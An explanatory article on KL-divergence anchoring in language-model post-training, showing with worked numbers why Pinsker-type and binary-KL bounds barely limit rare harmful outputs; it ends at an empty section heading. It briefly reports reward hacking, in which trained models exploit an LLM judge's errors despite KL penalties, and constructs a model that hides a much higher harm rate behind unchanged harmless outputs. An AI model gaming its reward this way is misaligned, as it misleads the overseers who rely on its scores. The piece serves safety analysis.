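# KL-divergence anchoring to a reference model as a bound on rare harmful outputs

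## Keeping a model close to a frozen reference

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It produces a response by drawing one token after another, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over token sequences. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) describes models this way, with a second, fixed distribution for the prompts. It calls the model a policy, the usual word in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying outputs and receiving a numerical reward.

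Further training changes a model's output distribution, so a developer who tests a model and then trains it on new data, or lets it keep learning in use, ends up with a model that nobody has tested to the same extent. A common restraint is to keep a frozen copy of the tested model, called the reference model (π0), and hold the further-trained model, called the adapted model (π), close to it. The distance between them is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and some engineers call the restraint a KL anchor, as *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) does.

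Whether such an anchor keeps a model safe depends on what it implies about particular bad outputs. A harmful event, A, is a set of harmful outputs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, similarly define events as sets of possible histories, such as all those after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An event can contain very many token sequences, and its probability is the sum of theirs. A has probability p under the reference and q under the adapted model. Testing the reference gives information about p, but the risk to users of the adapted model depends on q.

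### KL divergence and the nat

The divergence of the adapted model from the reference is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. For each output, divide its probability under the adapted model by its probability under the reference and take the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio; then average the logarithms over the outputs that the adapted model produces. The unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e, about 2.72, and equals about 1.44 bits.

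Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who sees the adapted model's outputs but doesn't know which of the two models produced them. The divergence is the amount of evidence the observer can expect to collect that the outputs came from the adapted model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when the adapted model gives some probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference.

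A case with three possible outcomes shows the arithmetic.

| Outcome | π0 | π | ln(π/π0) | π × ln(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.118 | −0.094 |
| Refusal | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.230 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.147 |

The divergence KL(π‖π0) is 0.147 nats. Almost all of the positive part comes from the harmful answer, which has become ten times as likely. The useful answer has become less likely, which reduces the total. Reversing the order of the models gives a KL(π0‖π) of only 0.073 nats, because the harmful answer's large log ratio is weighted by 0.01 instead of 0.10. Post-training objectives normally use KL(π‖π0), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This order is more natural for safety because it weights each output by how often the adapted model produces it.

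### Penalties, targets and budgets

"KL constraint" is a loose phrase, and people use it for three mechanisms that behave very differently.

The most common method is to penalise divergence from the reference. Training maximises the expected reward minus a fixed weight β times the KL divergence. In token-level implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, and the reward usually comes at the end of the response. The optimal policy under this objective has a closed form, which is the reference reweighted towards high-reward outputs. Each nat of divergence subtracts β from the objective, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty for any distance from the reference. Cohen and colleagues saw this when they trained an agent with a constant penalty per token. Once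 the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

A KL penalty implies a ceiling on the divergence if the reward is bounded. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the adapted model scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, which incurs no penalty, then β times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in reward. That gain is at most 1, so the divergence is at most 1/β, which is 10 nats for β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats for β = 0.001. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to nearly 1 takes about 13.8 nats, so a ceiling of 1,000 nats excludes nothing of interest. A learned reward without fixed bounds provides no such ceiling.

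Developers can also adjust β during training, raising it when the measured divergence is above a chosen target and lowering it when it is below. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe this as common practice and trace it to early work by Ziegler and colleagues on learning from human preferences. A more recent proposal, *expo* (2026), also replaces the fixed coefficient with adaptive regulation. Adjusting β brings the average divergence towards the target over many updates, but the model can overshoot between corrections.

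The remaining mechanism is a hard budget, an upper limit K that the divergence cannot exceed. Such limits are familiar in theory; Banerjee and colleagues, for example, define learning from human feedback as maximising reward subject to a limit on KL, averaged over prompts. Training code seldom enforces the limit, but Cohen and colleagues did so after their trouble with the penalty. They designed a network that takes the budget as an input and can only output policies that stay within it. Their agent held dialogues in transcripts of 256 tokens, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They raised the budget gradually to its final value during training.

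Only the hard budget limits the divergence regardless of the reward or how training goes. A guarantee that assumes the KL divergence is at most K therefore applies directly to a model with such a budget. For a model trained with a penalty or a target, someone first has to measure the divergence to establish K.

### Where the practice came from

KL anchoring has at least two sources, and neither was developed to bound rare harms. One is the conservative fine-tuning of sequence models. In 2017 Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned sequence generators with a method they called KL-control, which keeps the generator near a model already trained on data while a reward improves it. The other is the trust region in reinforcement learning, used by Schulman and colleagues in 2015 and 2017. It keeps each update close to the policy that collected the data because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, estimates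 of an action's value are reliable only near that policy. Because the centre of a trust region moves during training, many small updates can take a model far from where it started, even if each stays well inside its region.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaced the moving reference with a frozen one, often the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to score well on the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) established this approach for language models, and Cohen and colleagues name ChatGPT as its most prominent product.

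A reward model in RLHF is always somewhat wrong, and it is likely to be more wrong about text unlike its training data. According to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the language model in the region where those errors are small. They cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that true performance starts to fall once the divergence grows too large. Banerjee and colleagues add that the reference model reflects a large investment in training, and moving far from it risks losing abilities that the reward does not measure. They also remark that there is no universal reason to use KL as the measure of distance. Both purposes concern how good the model is on average, so a penalty can serve them well without checking one-in-a-million outputs.

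### What current recipes do with the term

KL regularisation towards a base policy can no longer be assumed in 2026, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used it. Much post-training now uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, but developers can choose the penalty's weight, and published values range from zero to 0.1.

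*ReviewGuard* (2026), on language models that assist peer review, is at the strict end, with a completely frozen reference and a weight of 0.1. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) and *Euston* (2026) both use 0.001, a hundred times smaller. *Euston* trains a model on mathematical statements, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. It says that such a low coefficient leaves the model substantial freedom to move, and gives this as the reason its separate test of general abilities matters. With rewards of 0 or 1, the 1/β ceiling is about 1,000 nats. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this figure is only a rough guide, but no plausible correction would bring it near 10.

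Other recipes set the KL weight to zero, including *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) and the reinforcement-learning runs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without a reference because two models did not fit into the memory of the two graphics processors available.

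A KL penalty sometimes seems to do little to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting its judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training runs in which one language model learned from scores given by another that acted as judge. The default run had no KL penalty, and the researchers also tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the models showed similar reward hacking when a stronger judge assessed the results. The experiment covers one judge and one base model, though its finding agrees with that of Gao and colleagues.

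DeepSeek's reports show the change at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term in its GRPO objective but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. The same objective also clips the ratio between the current policy and the recent policy that generated the samples. This clipping derives from trust-region methods and does not tie the model to the frozen reference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns to match more than ten specialist teachers on text that it generates itself. The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences, KL(π‖teacher), but the teachers are themselves products of fresh reinforcement learning, so closeness to them does not show that the model is close to one with a tested harm rate.

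A KL term in a training recipe can penalize distance from a model other than a tested reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) stabilizes its GRPO baseline with a KL penalty of weight 0.04 towards the snapshot that generated the current samples, because without it the error rose during training when rewards were sparse. Other teams replace the reference at intervals, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found worked better than a fixed or gradually weakening penalty.

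These few papers can't establish how common each choice is, and KL weights are hard to compare across recipes that scale rewards differently. But the papers show that a KL term is very weak evidence that a model is anchored unless we also know the term's weight, its reference and the divergence at the end of training.

### Why an unlikely output looks expensive

Enforcing a KL budget against a well-tested reference gives a developer some reason to expect safety. If an output is very unlikely under the reference and fairly likely under the adapted model, the likelihood ratio is huge, which adds to the divergence. Measures based only on differences between probabilities can miss the change, since moving from one in a million to one in a thousand alters a probability by less than 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, the same move is a factor of a thousand, or 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues state the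 intuition in its strongest form before they qualify it, saying that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. This is exactly right in the limiting case, where an output that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a rare output adds substantially to the KL divergence. They searched for token sequences that a reward model would rate highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Meta's Llama 2 chat model. A policy that produced this sequence just 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the chat model, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from it. Few KL limits would allow that much divergence for so small a gain in reward.

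Harmful responses can be far more probable than this, however, because they can be fluent, ordinary-looking text, and the probability of a harmful event is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible wordings. Suppose a service produces a million responses a day and p is one in a million for the reference model. The reference would produce one harmful response a day on average. The adapted model would produce a hundred at q = 1 in 10,000 and ten thousand at q = 1%.

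Under a budget of K nats, the harm rate can rise by more than a factor of e to the power K. The budget limits the average of the log ratios over all outputs, and an event that stays uncommon has little weight in that average even when its own ratio is large. In the three-outcome example, the divergence was 0.147 nats, and e to the power 0.147 is only 1.16, yet the harmful answer became ten times as likely. Finding how large q can become for a given p and K therefore requires a separate calculation.

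## Pinsker's inequality and why it says nothing about rare events

The standard way to turn a KL budget into a statement about q uses a simpler measure of distance, the total variation distance (TV). The TV between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For discrete outputs such as token sequences, it also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outputs. In the earlier three-outcome example, the probability of the useful answer fell by 0.10, while the refusal gained 0.01 and the harmful answer gained 0.09. Half the sum of these absolute changes is 0.10, which matches the rise in the probability of "anything other than a useful answer" from 0.10 to 0.20.

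Because total variation covers every event, q can exceed p by at most the total variation distance, whatever A is. Pinsker's inequality supplies the link to KL:

TV(π, π0) ≤ √(KL(π‖π0) / 2), and therefore q ≤ p + √(K/2).

Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, credits the proof to Csiszár and Kullback, and to Kemperman, who found it independently a little later. Sason defines total variation without the factor of one half, so the constant in the inequality is different there.

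In the three-outcome example, a divergence of 0.147 nats limits the total variation to 0.27, while the true value is 0.10. Pinsker's inequality also holds with the two models swapped, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Using the smaller KL(π0‖π) of 0.073 nats lowers the limit to 0.19.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof begins by sorting all outputs into two groups, those in A and those outside it. An observer who learns only the group has less evidence about which model is running than one who reads the whole output, so the divergence between the two sorted distributions is at most K. What remains is the binary KL, the divergence between two yes-or-no variables:

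kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes to prove a refined version of Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality discussed below.

For a fixed p, the binary KL is zero and flat at q = p, and it curves upwards on both sides. Its second derivative, which measures the curvature, is 1/(q(1 − q)). *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) bases its short version of the argument on this never being less than 4, its value at q = ½. A curve that starts flat at zero and bends at least that sharply must lie on or above 2(q − p)². So 2(q − p)² is at most K, and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

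### The numbers at one in a million

If p is one in a million, a budget of K = 0.01 limits q to 7%. That budget is very tight, a thousandth of the smaller one that Cohen and colleagues imposed on their dialogue agent. Yet for the service with a million responses a day, the inequality would allow some 70,000 harmful ones daily, compared with one from the reference model. At K = 1 the limit is 71%, and from K = 2 upwards it exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer rules out any value of q.

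To conclude that the harm rate has at most doubled, a developer needs the added term √(K/2) to be no larger than p. This requires K ≤ 2p², or 2 × 10⁻¹² nats for p = 10⁻⁶. Nobody could train to this tolerance, or even measure K that precisely, with ordinary methods. A log-probability in single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, typically has a much larger rounding error.

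These figures are limits on what the inequality can prove. They don't show that a model within 0.01 nats of its reference could produce harm 7% of the time, and a calculation that keeps p in the formula gives a tighter upper bound.

Pinsker's inequality gives a weak guarantee for rare events because it is additive. It allows any event's probability to rise by up to √(K/2), however small that probability was under the reference model. At K = 0.01, the bound allows an event with probability one half to rise to 57% under the adapted model, which is a modest change. It also allows an event with probability one in a billion to rise to 7%, an increase by a factor of 70 million.

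Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for an event of probability one half. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, it allows the probability to rise from 50% to 57.07%, and the true maximum is 57.06%. A tighter inequality between KL and total variation therefore could not give a useful bound for rare events, because total variation must also cover events of probability one half. Limiting total variation directly during training, instead of KL, would still give an additive bound, which allows the same absolute increase in probability for rare events as for common ones.

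The proof of Pinsker's inequality drops the rarity of A when it replaces the curvature of the binary KL with 4, the value for a coin toss. At q = one in a million, the curvature is about a million. The replacement makes the formula simple and valid for every p, but loses nearly all the information about small probabilities. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, accordingly presents Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of a bound stated in binary KL.

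Rare harms call for a multiplicative guarantee, q ≤ c × p, where p is the probability of the harm under the reference model, q is its probability under the new policy, and c is a modest factor. With c = 10, a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most one in 100,000. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe an additive guarantee as the standard approach to improving a policy safely, in which the new policy's risk is at most the reference's risk plus a penalty that grows with the divergence. They object that users want to set a level of risk but must instead set a divergence budget and find by trial and error how the two are related. Their method caps the likelihood ratio, and a cap that holds for every output gives a multiplicative guarantee.

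### Larger budgets and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality

Pinsker's inequality has a second defect, which is easier to repair. Total variation can never exceed 1, yet √(K/2) grows without limit. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality avoids this:

TV(π, π0) ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)).

The Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays below 1 for any finite K. According to Sason, Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound up to K = 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter beyond that. For p = one in a million, the two bounds compare as follows.

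| KL budget K (nats) | Limit on q from Pinsker | Limit on q from Bretagnolle-Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 71% | 80% |
| 2 | none | 93% |
| 10 | none | 99.998% |

At 10 nats, Bretagnolle-Huber guarantees only that about two responses in 100,000 are harmless, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the adapted model. When K is small, the inequality is slightly weaker than Pinsker's. Proving that q is at most 2p requires K to be about p², or 10⁻¹² nats, which is half the K that Pinsker's inequality allows.

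Statisticians use the inequality for a different purpose. They prove that some estimation problems are hard by showing that two possible states of the world produce data that no method can separate perfectly. Such a proof requires the total variation to be below 1, even slightly. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the inequality, and a variant by Tsybakov, for divergences of 2 nats or more, where Pinsker's is vacuous.

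Using a tighter bound changes little. Sason compares the Bretagnolle-Huber bound with a tighter one by Vajda at a KL divergence of 4 nats. With total variation as defined here, Bretagnolle-Huber gives a limit of 0.991 and Vajda gives about 0.987. Both bounds must still cover all events at once, and neither depends on p.

### Average losses and common events

Pinsker's inequality works well for the quantities that developers usually monitor. If every output receives a score between 0 and 1, the average scores of two models differ by at most their total variation distance, which the inequality bounds at 0.022 when K = 0.001. If the reference has an average helpfulness score of 0.80 and a refusal rate of 30%, the adapted model scores at least 0.78 and refuses between 28% and 32% of the time. These bounds hold regardless of how the model changed.

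Total variation also limits how well an observer can tell two models apart. Suppose an observer sees a single output and must guess which of two equally likely models produced it. The best strategy succeeds with probability one half plus half the total variation distance. At K = 0.001, this is at most 51.1%, barely better than chance. A harmful output that appears once in ten thousand responses hardly affects this success rate because the observer almost never sees it, but it may be the only difference that matters for safety.

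A similar square root appears in learning theory, in bounds that compare a predictor's average loss on its training examples with its average loss on new data. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, quote a classic one for randomly chosen predictors. With m training examples, the average true loss exceeds the average training loss by at most

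√( (KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The KL term here compares two distributions over predictors, one fixed before training and one chosen after it. With a KL of 10 nats, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points. For a classifier that errs on 5% of cases this is a strong result, but it can't confirm an error rate of one in a million. Atbir and colleagues raise a related objection, that bounds on expected loss often fail to capture high error rates in small subgroups, and they derive bounds for risk measures that give those subgroups more weight.

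### Expected cost in safe reinforcement learning

The best-known use of Pinsker's inequality for safety concerns robots and other agents that act over many steps. It grew out of work in 2002 by Kakade and Langford, who studied a cautious update that keeps the old policy but follows a new one with a small probability α at each step. They proved a lower bound on the performance of this mixed policy, with a penalty proportional to α².

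Few practical systems mix policies in this way. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any new policy by replacing α with the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. They then used a slightly weaker form of Pinsker's inequality to replace total variation with KL divergence. The theoretical penalty would have made each update very small, so they instead limited the average KL divergence across states, which they called a heuristic approximation. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, later gave the heuristic some justification by proving a version of the bound that uses only the average divergence.

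Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, applies the same reasoning to costs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, considered an agent that collects rewards and also incurs costs, for example whenever a robot is in an unsafe position. The expected total cost, with later steps discounted, must stay below a limit d. At each update, the method uses data from the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. It accepts only policies whose predicted cost is within d and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. The prediction is imperfect because a new policy visits different states. The theorem limits the error:

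expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The √(2δ) comes from Pinsker's inequality and a further step from the divergence in each state to the average over states. The (1 − γ)² in the denominator reflects how small differences in action accumulate over a long run.

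The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which make the added term about 5,600 times ε. In one task, a simulated robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe zone, so its discounted total could never exceed 200. The theorem is therefore vacuous for this task if ε is above 0.036. The limits d ranged from 0.1 to 10 across the experiments.

The robots nevertheless kept their costs close to the limits, and almost exactly at them in the simplest tasks. The theorem can't explain this at the settings used. Achiam and colleagues ran an approximation of the theorem's update, and in most tasks they made the constraint stricter by adding a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. Their results are good evidence that the method controls average costs that arise often enough to measure.

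Work on language models still relies on Pinsker's inequality. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) cites it to justify a KL trust region, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* uses it to guarantee that an update does not lower expected reward. Both papers measure distance from the policy that generated the latest samples, not from a frozen reference.

### When the cost is a one-in-a-million failure

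We can also apply the CPO theorem to a rare catastrophe. Let the cost be 1 if the agent causes a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Apart from discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of failure. Suppose the old policy fails in one episode in a million and the developer sets d to that rate.

The failure's rarity could enter the theorem only through ε, but ε is a maximum over states. If the old policy would avoid the failure and the new one would cause it in even one state, including one the agent hardly ever reaches, ε is close to 1. The added term is then about 5,600, though a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to one in a million would require δ to be about 3 × 10⁻²² nats. If δ stays at 0.01, ε has to be below 2 in ten billion, and that limit applies to every state, including those one step from the failure.

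Assigning a higher cost to each failure does not help. With a cost of a million per failure, the old policy's expected cost becomes 1, but ε and the added term also grow by a factor of a million. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case constraint violation at each update, where "worst case" means the worst new policy that the update could select. The constraint is still on an average over episodes, so the bound does not cover catastrophes.

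*TRC* (2023) instead constrains the conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. This measure is better for costs with a heavy tail. But if one episode in a million is a failure, the worst 5% of episodes still contain 49,999 harmless ones for every failure.

Rare failures are also hard to detect by sampling, and no inequality changes that. In one of the CPO experiments, each update used 100,000 steps of experience in episodes of 500 steps, or 200 episodes. If one episode in a million failed, about one batch in 5,000 would contain a failure. In all the others the measured cost would be zero, whether the policy was becoming safer or more dangerous. Achiam and colleagues' predictor of unsafe states can give earlier warning, but only when failures are frequent enough to provide examples of those states to learn from.

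## The tightest bound on one event

The proof of Pinsker's inequality passes through a stronger statement just before it discards the rarity of A. The binary KL between the two harm rates cannot exceed the KL budget for the whole output:

kl(q‖p) ≤ K.

For a given p and K, the largest q that satisfies this inequality is an upper bound on the adapted model's harm rate. It is also the tightest bound that p and K alone can give, because some model reaches it.

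### From whole outputs to a yes-or-no question

If we sort all outputs into harmful and harmless ones, the divergence between the two models splits exactly into three parts. *ThinkSafe* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, uses the split in its own derivation of Pinsker's inequality:

KL(π‖π0) = kl(q‖p) + q × KL(inside A) + (1 − q) × KL(outside A).

The first part, the binary KL, measures how much the harm rate has changed. "KL inside A" compares how the two models divide their probability among the harmful outputs, given that the output is harmful, and "KL outside A" does the same for the harmless ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so the binary KL is at most the total KL.

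In the earlier three-outcome example, the binary KL accounts for 0.1445 of the 0.1466 nats. The inside term is zero because there is only one harmful answer, so the remaining 0.0021 nats come from the harmless side, where refusals became more likely relative to useful answers. For p = 1% and K = 0.1466, the largest possible q is 10.1%, so the model's q of 10% is very close to the worst case.

The inequality is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any way of summarising an output. Replacing each output with a label, a length or a score cannot make two models easier to tell apart. Suppose a judge gives each output a harm score between 0 and 1, and we flag the output at random with a probability equal to its score. The flag is a yes-or-no variable whose probability is the model's average score. The random draw adds no information about which model is running, so the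 binary KL between the two models' average scores is also at most K. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) use this technique in *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* to study the average loss in the worst outcomes of a learning process.

### The bound in numbers

For a fixed p, the binary KL is zero at q = p and rises steadily to ln(1/p) at q = 1. No simple formula gives the q at which the KL equals K, but binary search can find it. Seldin suggests the same method for the related problem of solving for the second argument. The table gives results for two reference harm rates, together with a simpler formula explained below.

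| KL budget K (nats) | Largest q, p = 1 in a million | Simpler formula, p = 1 in a million | Largest q, p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 0.079% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 41.2% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 77.4% | 52% |
| 13.82 | 100% | none | 70% |

The exact bound is much tighter than Pinsker's when K is small. At K = 0.01 nats, the service with a million responses a day could produce about 1,570 harmful ones, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows about 70,000. At K = 10 nats, the exact bound allows about 760,000 a day. Once K reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.82 nats for a one-in-a-million event, the bound allows every response from the adapted model to be harmful.

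For quick estimates there is a formula that needs no search:

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* proves it in two lines. The binary KL equals q ln(1/p) − h(q) plus a nonnegative term. Here h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no variable and is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. So q ln(1/p) − ln 2 is at most K, and rearranging gives the formula.

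The formula is loose when q is near 0 or 1, because h(q) is then far below ln 2. With a budget of zero, the two models must be identical, but the formula still gives a bound of 5% for a one-in-a-million event. Below about 0.005 nats, Pinsker's inequality is tighter. The formula is tightest when q is near one half, which for p = one in a million corresponds to a budget of about 6.2 nats. *Fano's inequality for random variables* has a sharper version with ln(2 − p) in place of ln 2, but the two constants are practically equal for a rare event.

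The exact bound improves less on Pinsker's inequality when harms are common. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to the average verdict of a safety judge, and its exploratory training runs had unsafe rates of 15% to 24%. If p is 15% and K is 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits q to 22.1% and the exact bound limits it to 20.3%.

### A model that reaches the bound

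To show that some model reaches the binary KL bound, we can construct one.

We can construct a new model from the reference by choosing the q at which kl(q‖p) = K, then multiplying the probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every harmless output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The new probabilities add up to 1, and the harmful ones add up to q. Because all probabilities within each group change by the same factor, the two models have the same conditional distribution over harmful outputs, and the same one over harmless outputs. The second and third parts of the divergence are therefore zero, so the total divergence is kl(q‖p), which equals K.

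For p = one in a million and K = 1, q is 9.51%. Every harmful output becomes about 95,100 times as likely, and every harmless one keeps 90.5% of its former probability. The harmful outputs contribute 0.0951 × 11.46 = 1.09 nats to the divergence. The harmless ones have a slightly negative log ratio, which reduces the total by 0.09 to exactly 1 nat. A developer who looked only at the harmless outputs would find the same mix of styles, topics and quality as before.

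Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy that chooses one token at a time, as a language model does, can produce the reweighted distribution. The policy gives each next token its conditional probability under that distribution. They use the construction for a different purpose, with the outputs that earn a very high reward in place of A.

This policy has an explicit form. For any unfinished text s, let g(s) be the probability that the reference, continuing from s, ends with a harmful output. Define

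r(s) = g(s) × q/p + (1 − g(s)) × (1 − q)/(1 − p).

The adapted model's probability for the next token is the reference's probability multiplied by the value of r after the token and divided by the value of r before it. At the start of a response, g equals p and r equals 1. Tokens that leave the chance of harm unchanged keep their reference probabilities, and tokens that raise it become more likely. In the example with K = 1, if the reference has a 50% chance of going on to cause harm after a partial response, the adapted model would produce that partial response about 47,600 times as often as the reference does.

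So a KL budget does not rule out this model. The construction assumes that a network can represent g(s) accurately, and it gives no reason to expect training to produce such a network. A developer who can show that training does not produce one has additional evidence of safety, but the KL budget does not provide that evidence.

### Rarity helps only through its logarithm

A one-in-a-billion event is a thousand times rarer than a one-in-a-million event, yet the table's limits for it are only 1.4 to 2 times lower. This is because the bound depends on p through ln(1/p), which rises from 13.8 to 20.7, a factor of 1.5. Making the reference a thousand times safer therefore makes the guarantee for the adapted model at best about twice as good.

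Bongole and colleagues solve the inequality for its other argument. In the notation used here, their result is

p ≥ exp( −(K + h(q)) / q ).

An adapted model can have the harm rate q only if the reference's rate was at least the right-hand side, which is about 10⁻⁴⁶ for K = 1 and q = 1%. A budget of 1 nat therefore guarantees a harm rate below 1% only if the reference causes the harm less than about once in 10⁴⁶ responses. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.1% would require a reference rate below about one in 10⁴³⁸.

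Suppose the harmful event is printing a particular 128-bit key that the reference could produce only by guessing, so that p is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A model within 1 nat of the reference could still print the key in 1.2% of its responses. It would have to learn the key from somewhere, such as its new training data, but if it did, the KL budget would allow it to leak the key many times a day.

The same arithmetic appears in work on mathematical reasoning, where the rare event is a correct solution. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider problems that a model solves only once in N attempts. They sort outputs into correct and incorrect, and find that raising the success rate to η requires a divergence of at least about η ln N − h(η). For η = 90%, this is 2.2 nats at N = 16 and 12.1 nats at N = one million, so a solution that is 62,500 times rarer requires only five to six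 times the divergence. Rao and colleagues worry that the required divergence is too large, since they expect large shifts to make training unstable. Someone relying on a KL budget for safety has the opposite worry, that it grows too slowly as the event becomes rarer.

Statisticians who study extreme losses, such as those from floods or market crashes, face the same weakness. They estimate a distribution of losses, then ask how heavy the tail could be if the true distribution lies within a fixed divergence of the estimate. Suppose the estimated probability of a loss above x is e^(−x). Under a KL limit of K, the worst-case probability falls only as roughly K/x for large x, so losses with almost no probability under the estimate remain plausible. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) proves that a fixed KL limit, however small, always allows distributions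 with heavier tails than the estimate. Sometimes these have an infinite average loss even when the estimate's is finite. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) compares a family of divergences, in which KL gives the heaviest worst-case tails, and warns that choosing KL may lead to pessimistic estimates.

### The budget that keeps a rare event rare

A developer would usually rather start from the harm rate that is acceptable and work back to the budget. Suppose q may be at most c times p. The required budget is kl(cp‖p), and as long as cp is small this is very nearly

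K = (c ln c − c + 1) × p.

| Largest acceptable increase | Budget as a multiple of p | Budget in nats for p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.39 | 0.00000039 |
| 10 times | 14 | 0.000014 |
| 100 times | 362 | 0.00036 |
| 1,000 times | 5,909 | 0.0059 |

To guarantee that the event's probability doesn't double, the budget has to be of the same order as that probability. Pinsker's inequality would require a budget of 2p², which is about 190,000 times smaller. Even the larger budget is far too strict by the standards of language model training. The smaller of the budgets used by Cohen and colleagues, 10 nats, is about 26 million times larger.

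This formula holds because the divergence weights each output's log ratio by its probability under the adapted model. Doubling the probability of harmful outputs from p to 2p gives them a log ratio of ln 2, or 0.69, so weighted by 2p they contribute 1.39p. The harmless outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts p and leaves 0.39p. Doubling an event that starts at 10% takes 0.044 nats, over a hundred thousand times as much as doubling a one-in-a-million event, because the more common event has far more weight.

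The budget must also be so small because a doubled harm rate is hard for an observer to detect from the model's responses. Evidence from independent responses adds up, so a model at 0.39p nats from the reference supplies an expected 0.39 nats over 1/p responses. If p is one in a million, the observer could read a million responses and still have little idea whether the harm rate had doubled. Any budget that rules out doubling must therefore exclude models that are this hard to distinguish from the reference. With a budget of 0.01 nats, a million responses could supply an expected 10,000 nats of evidence, so the budget allows many models that are easy to tell apart from the reference, including some that are over a thousand times as harmful.

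### When the divergence runs the other way

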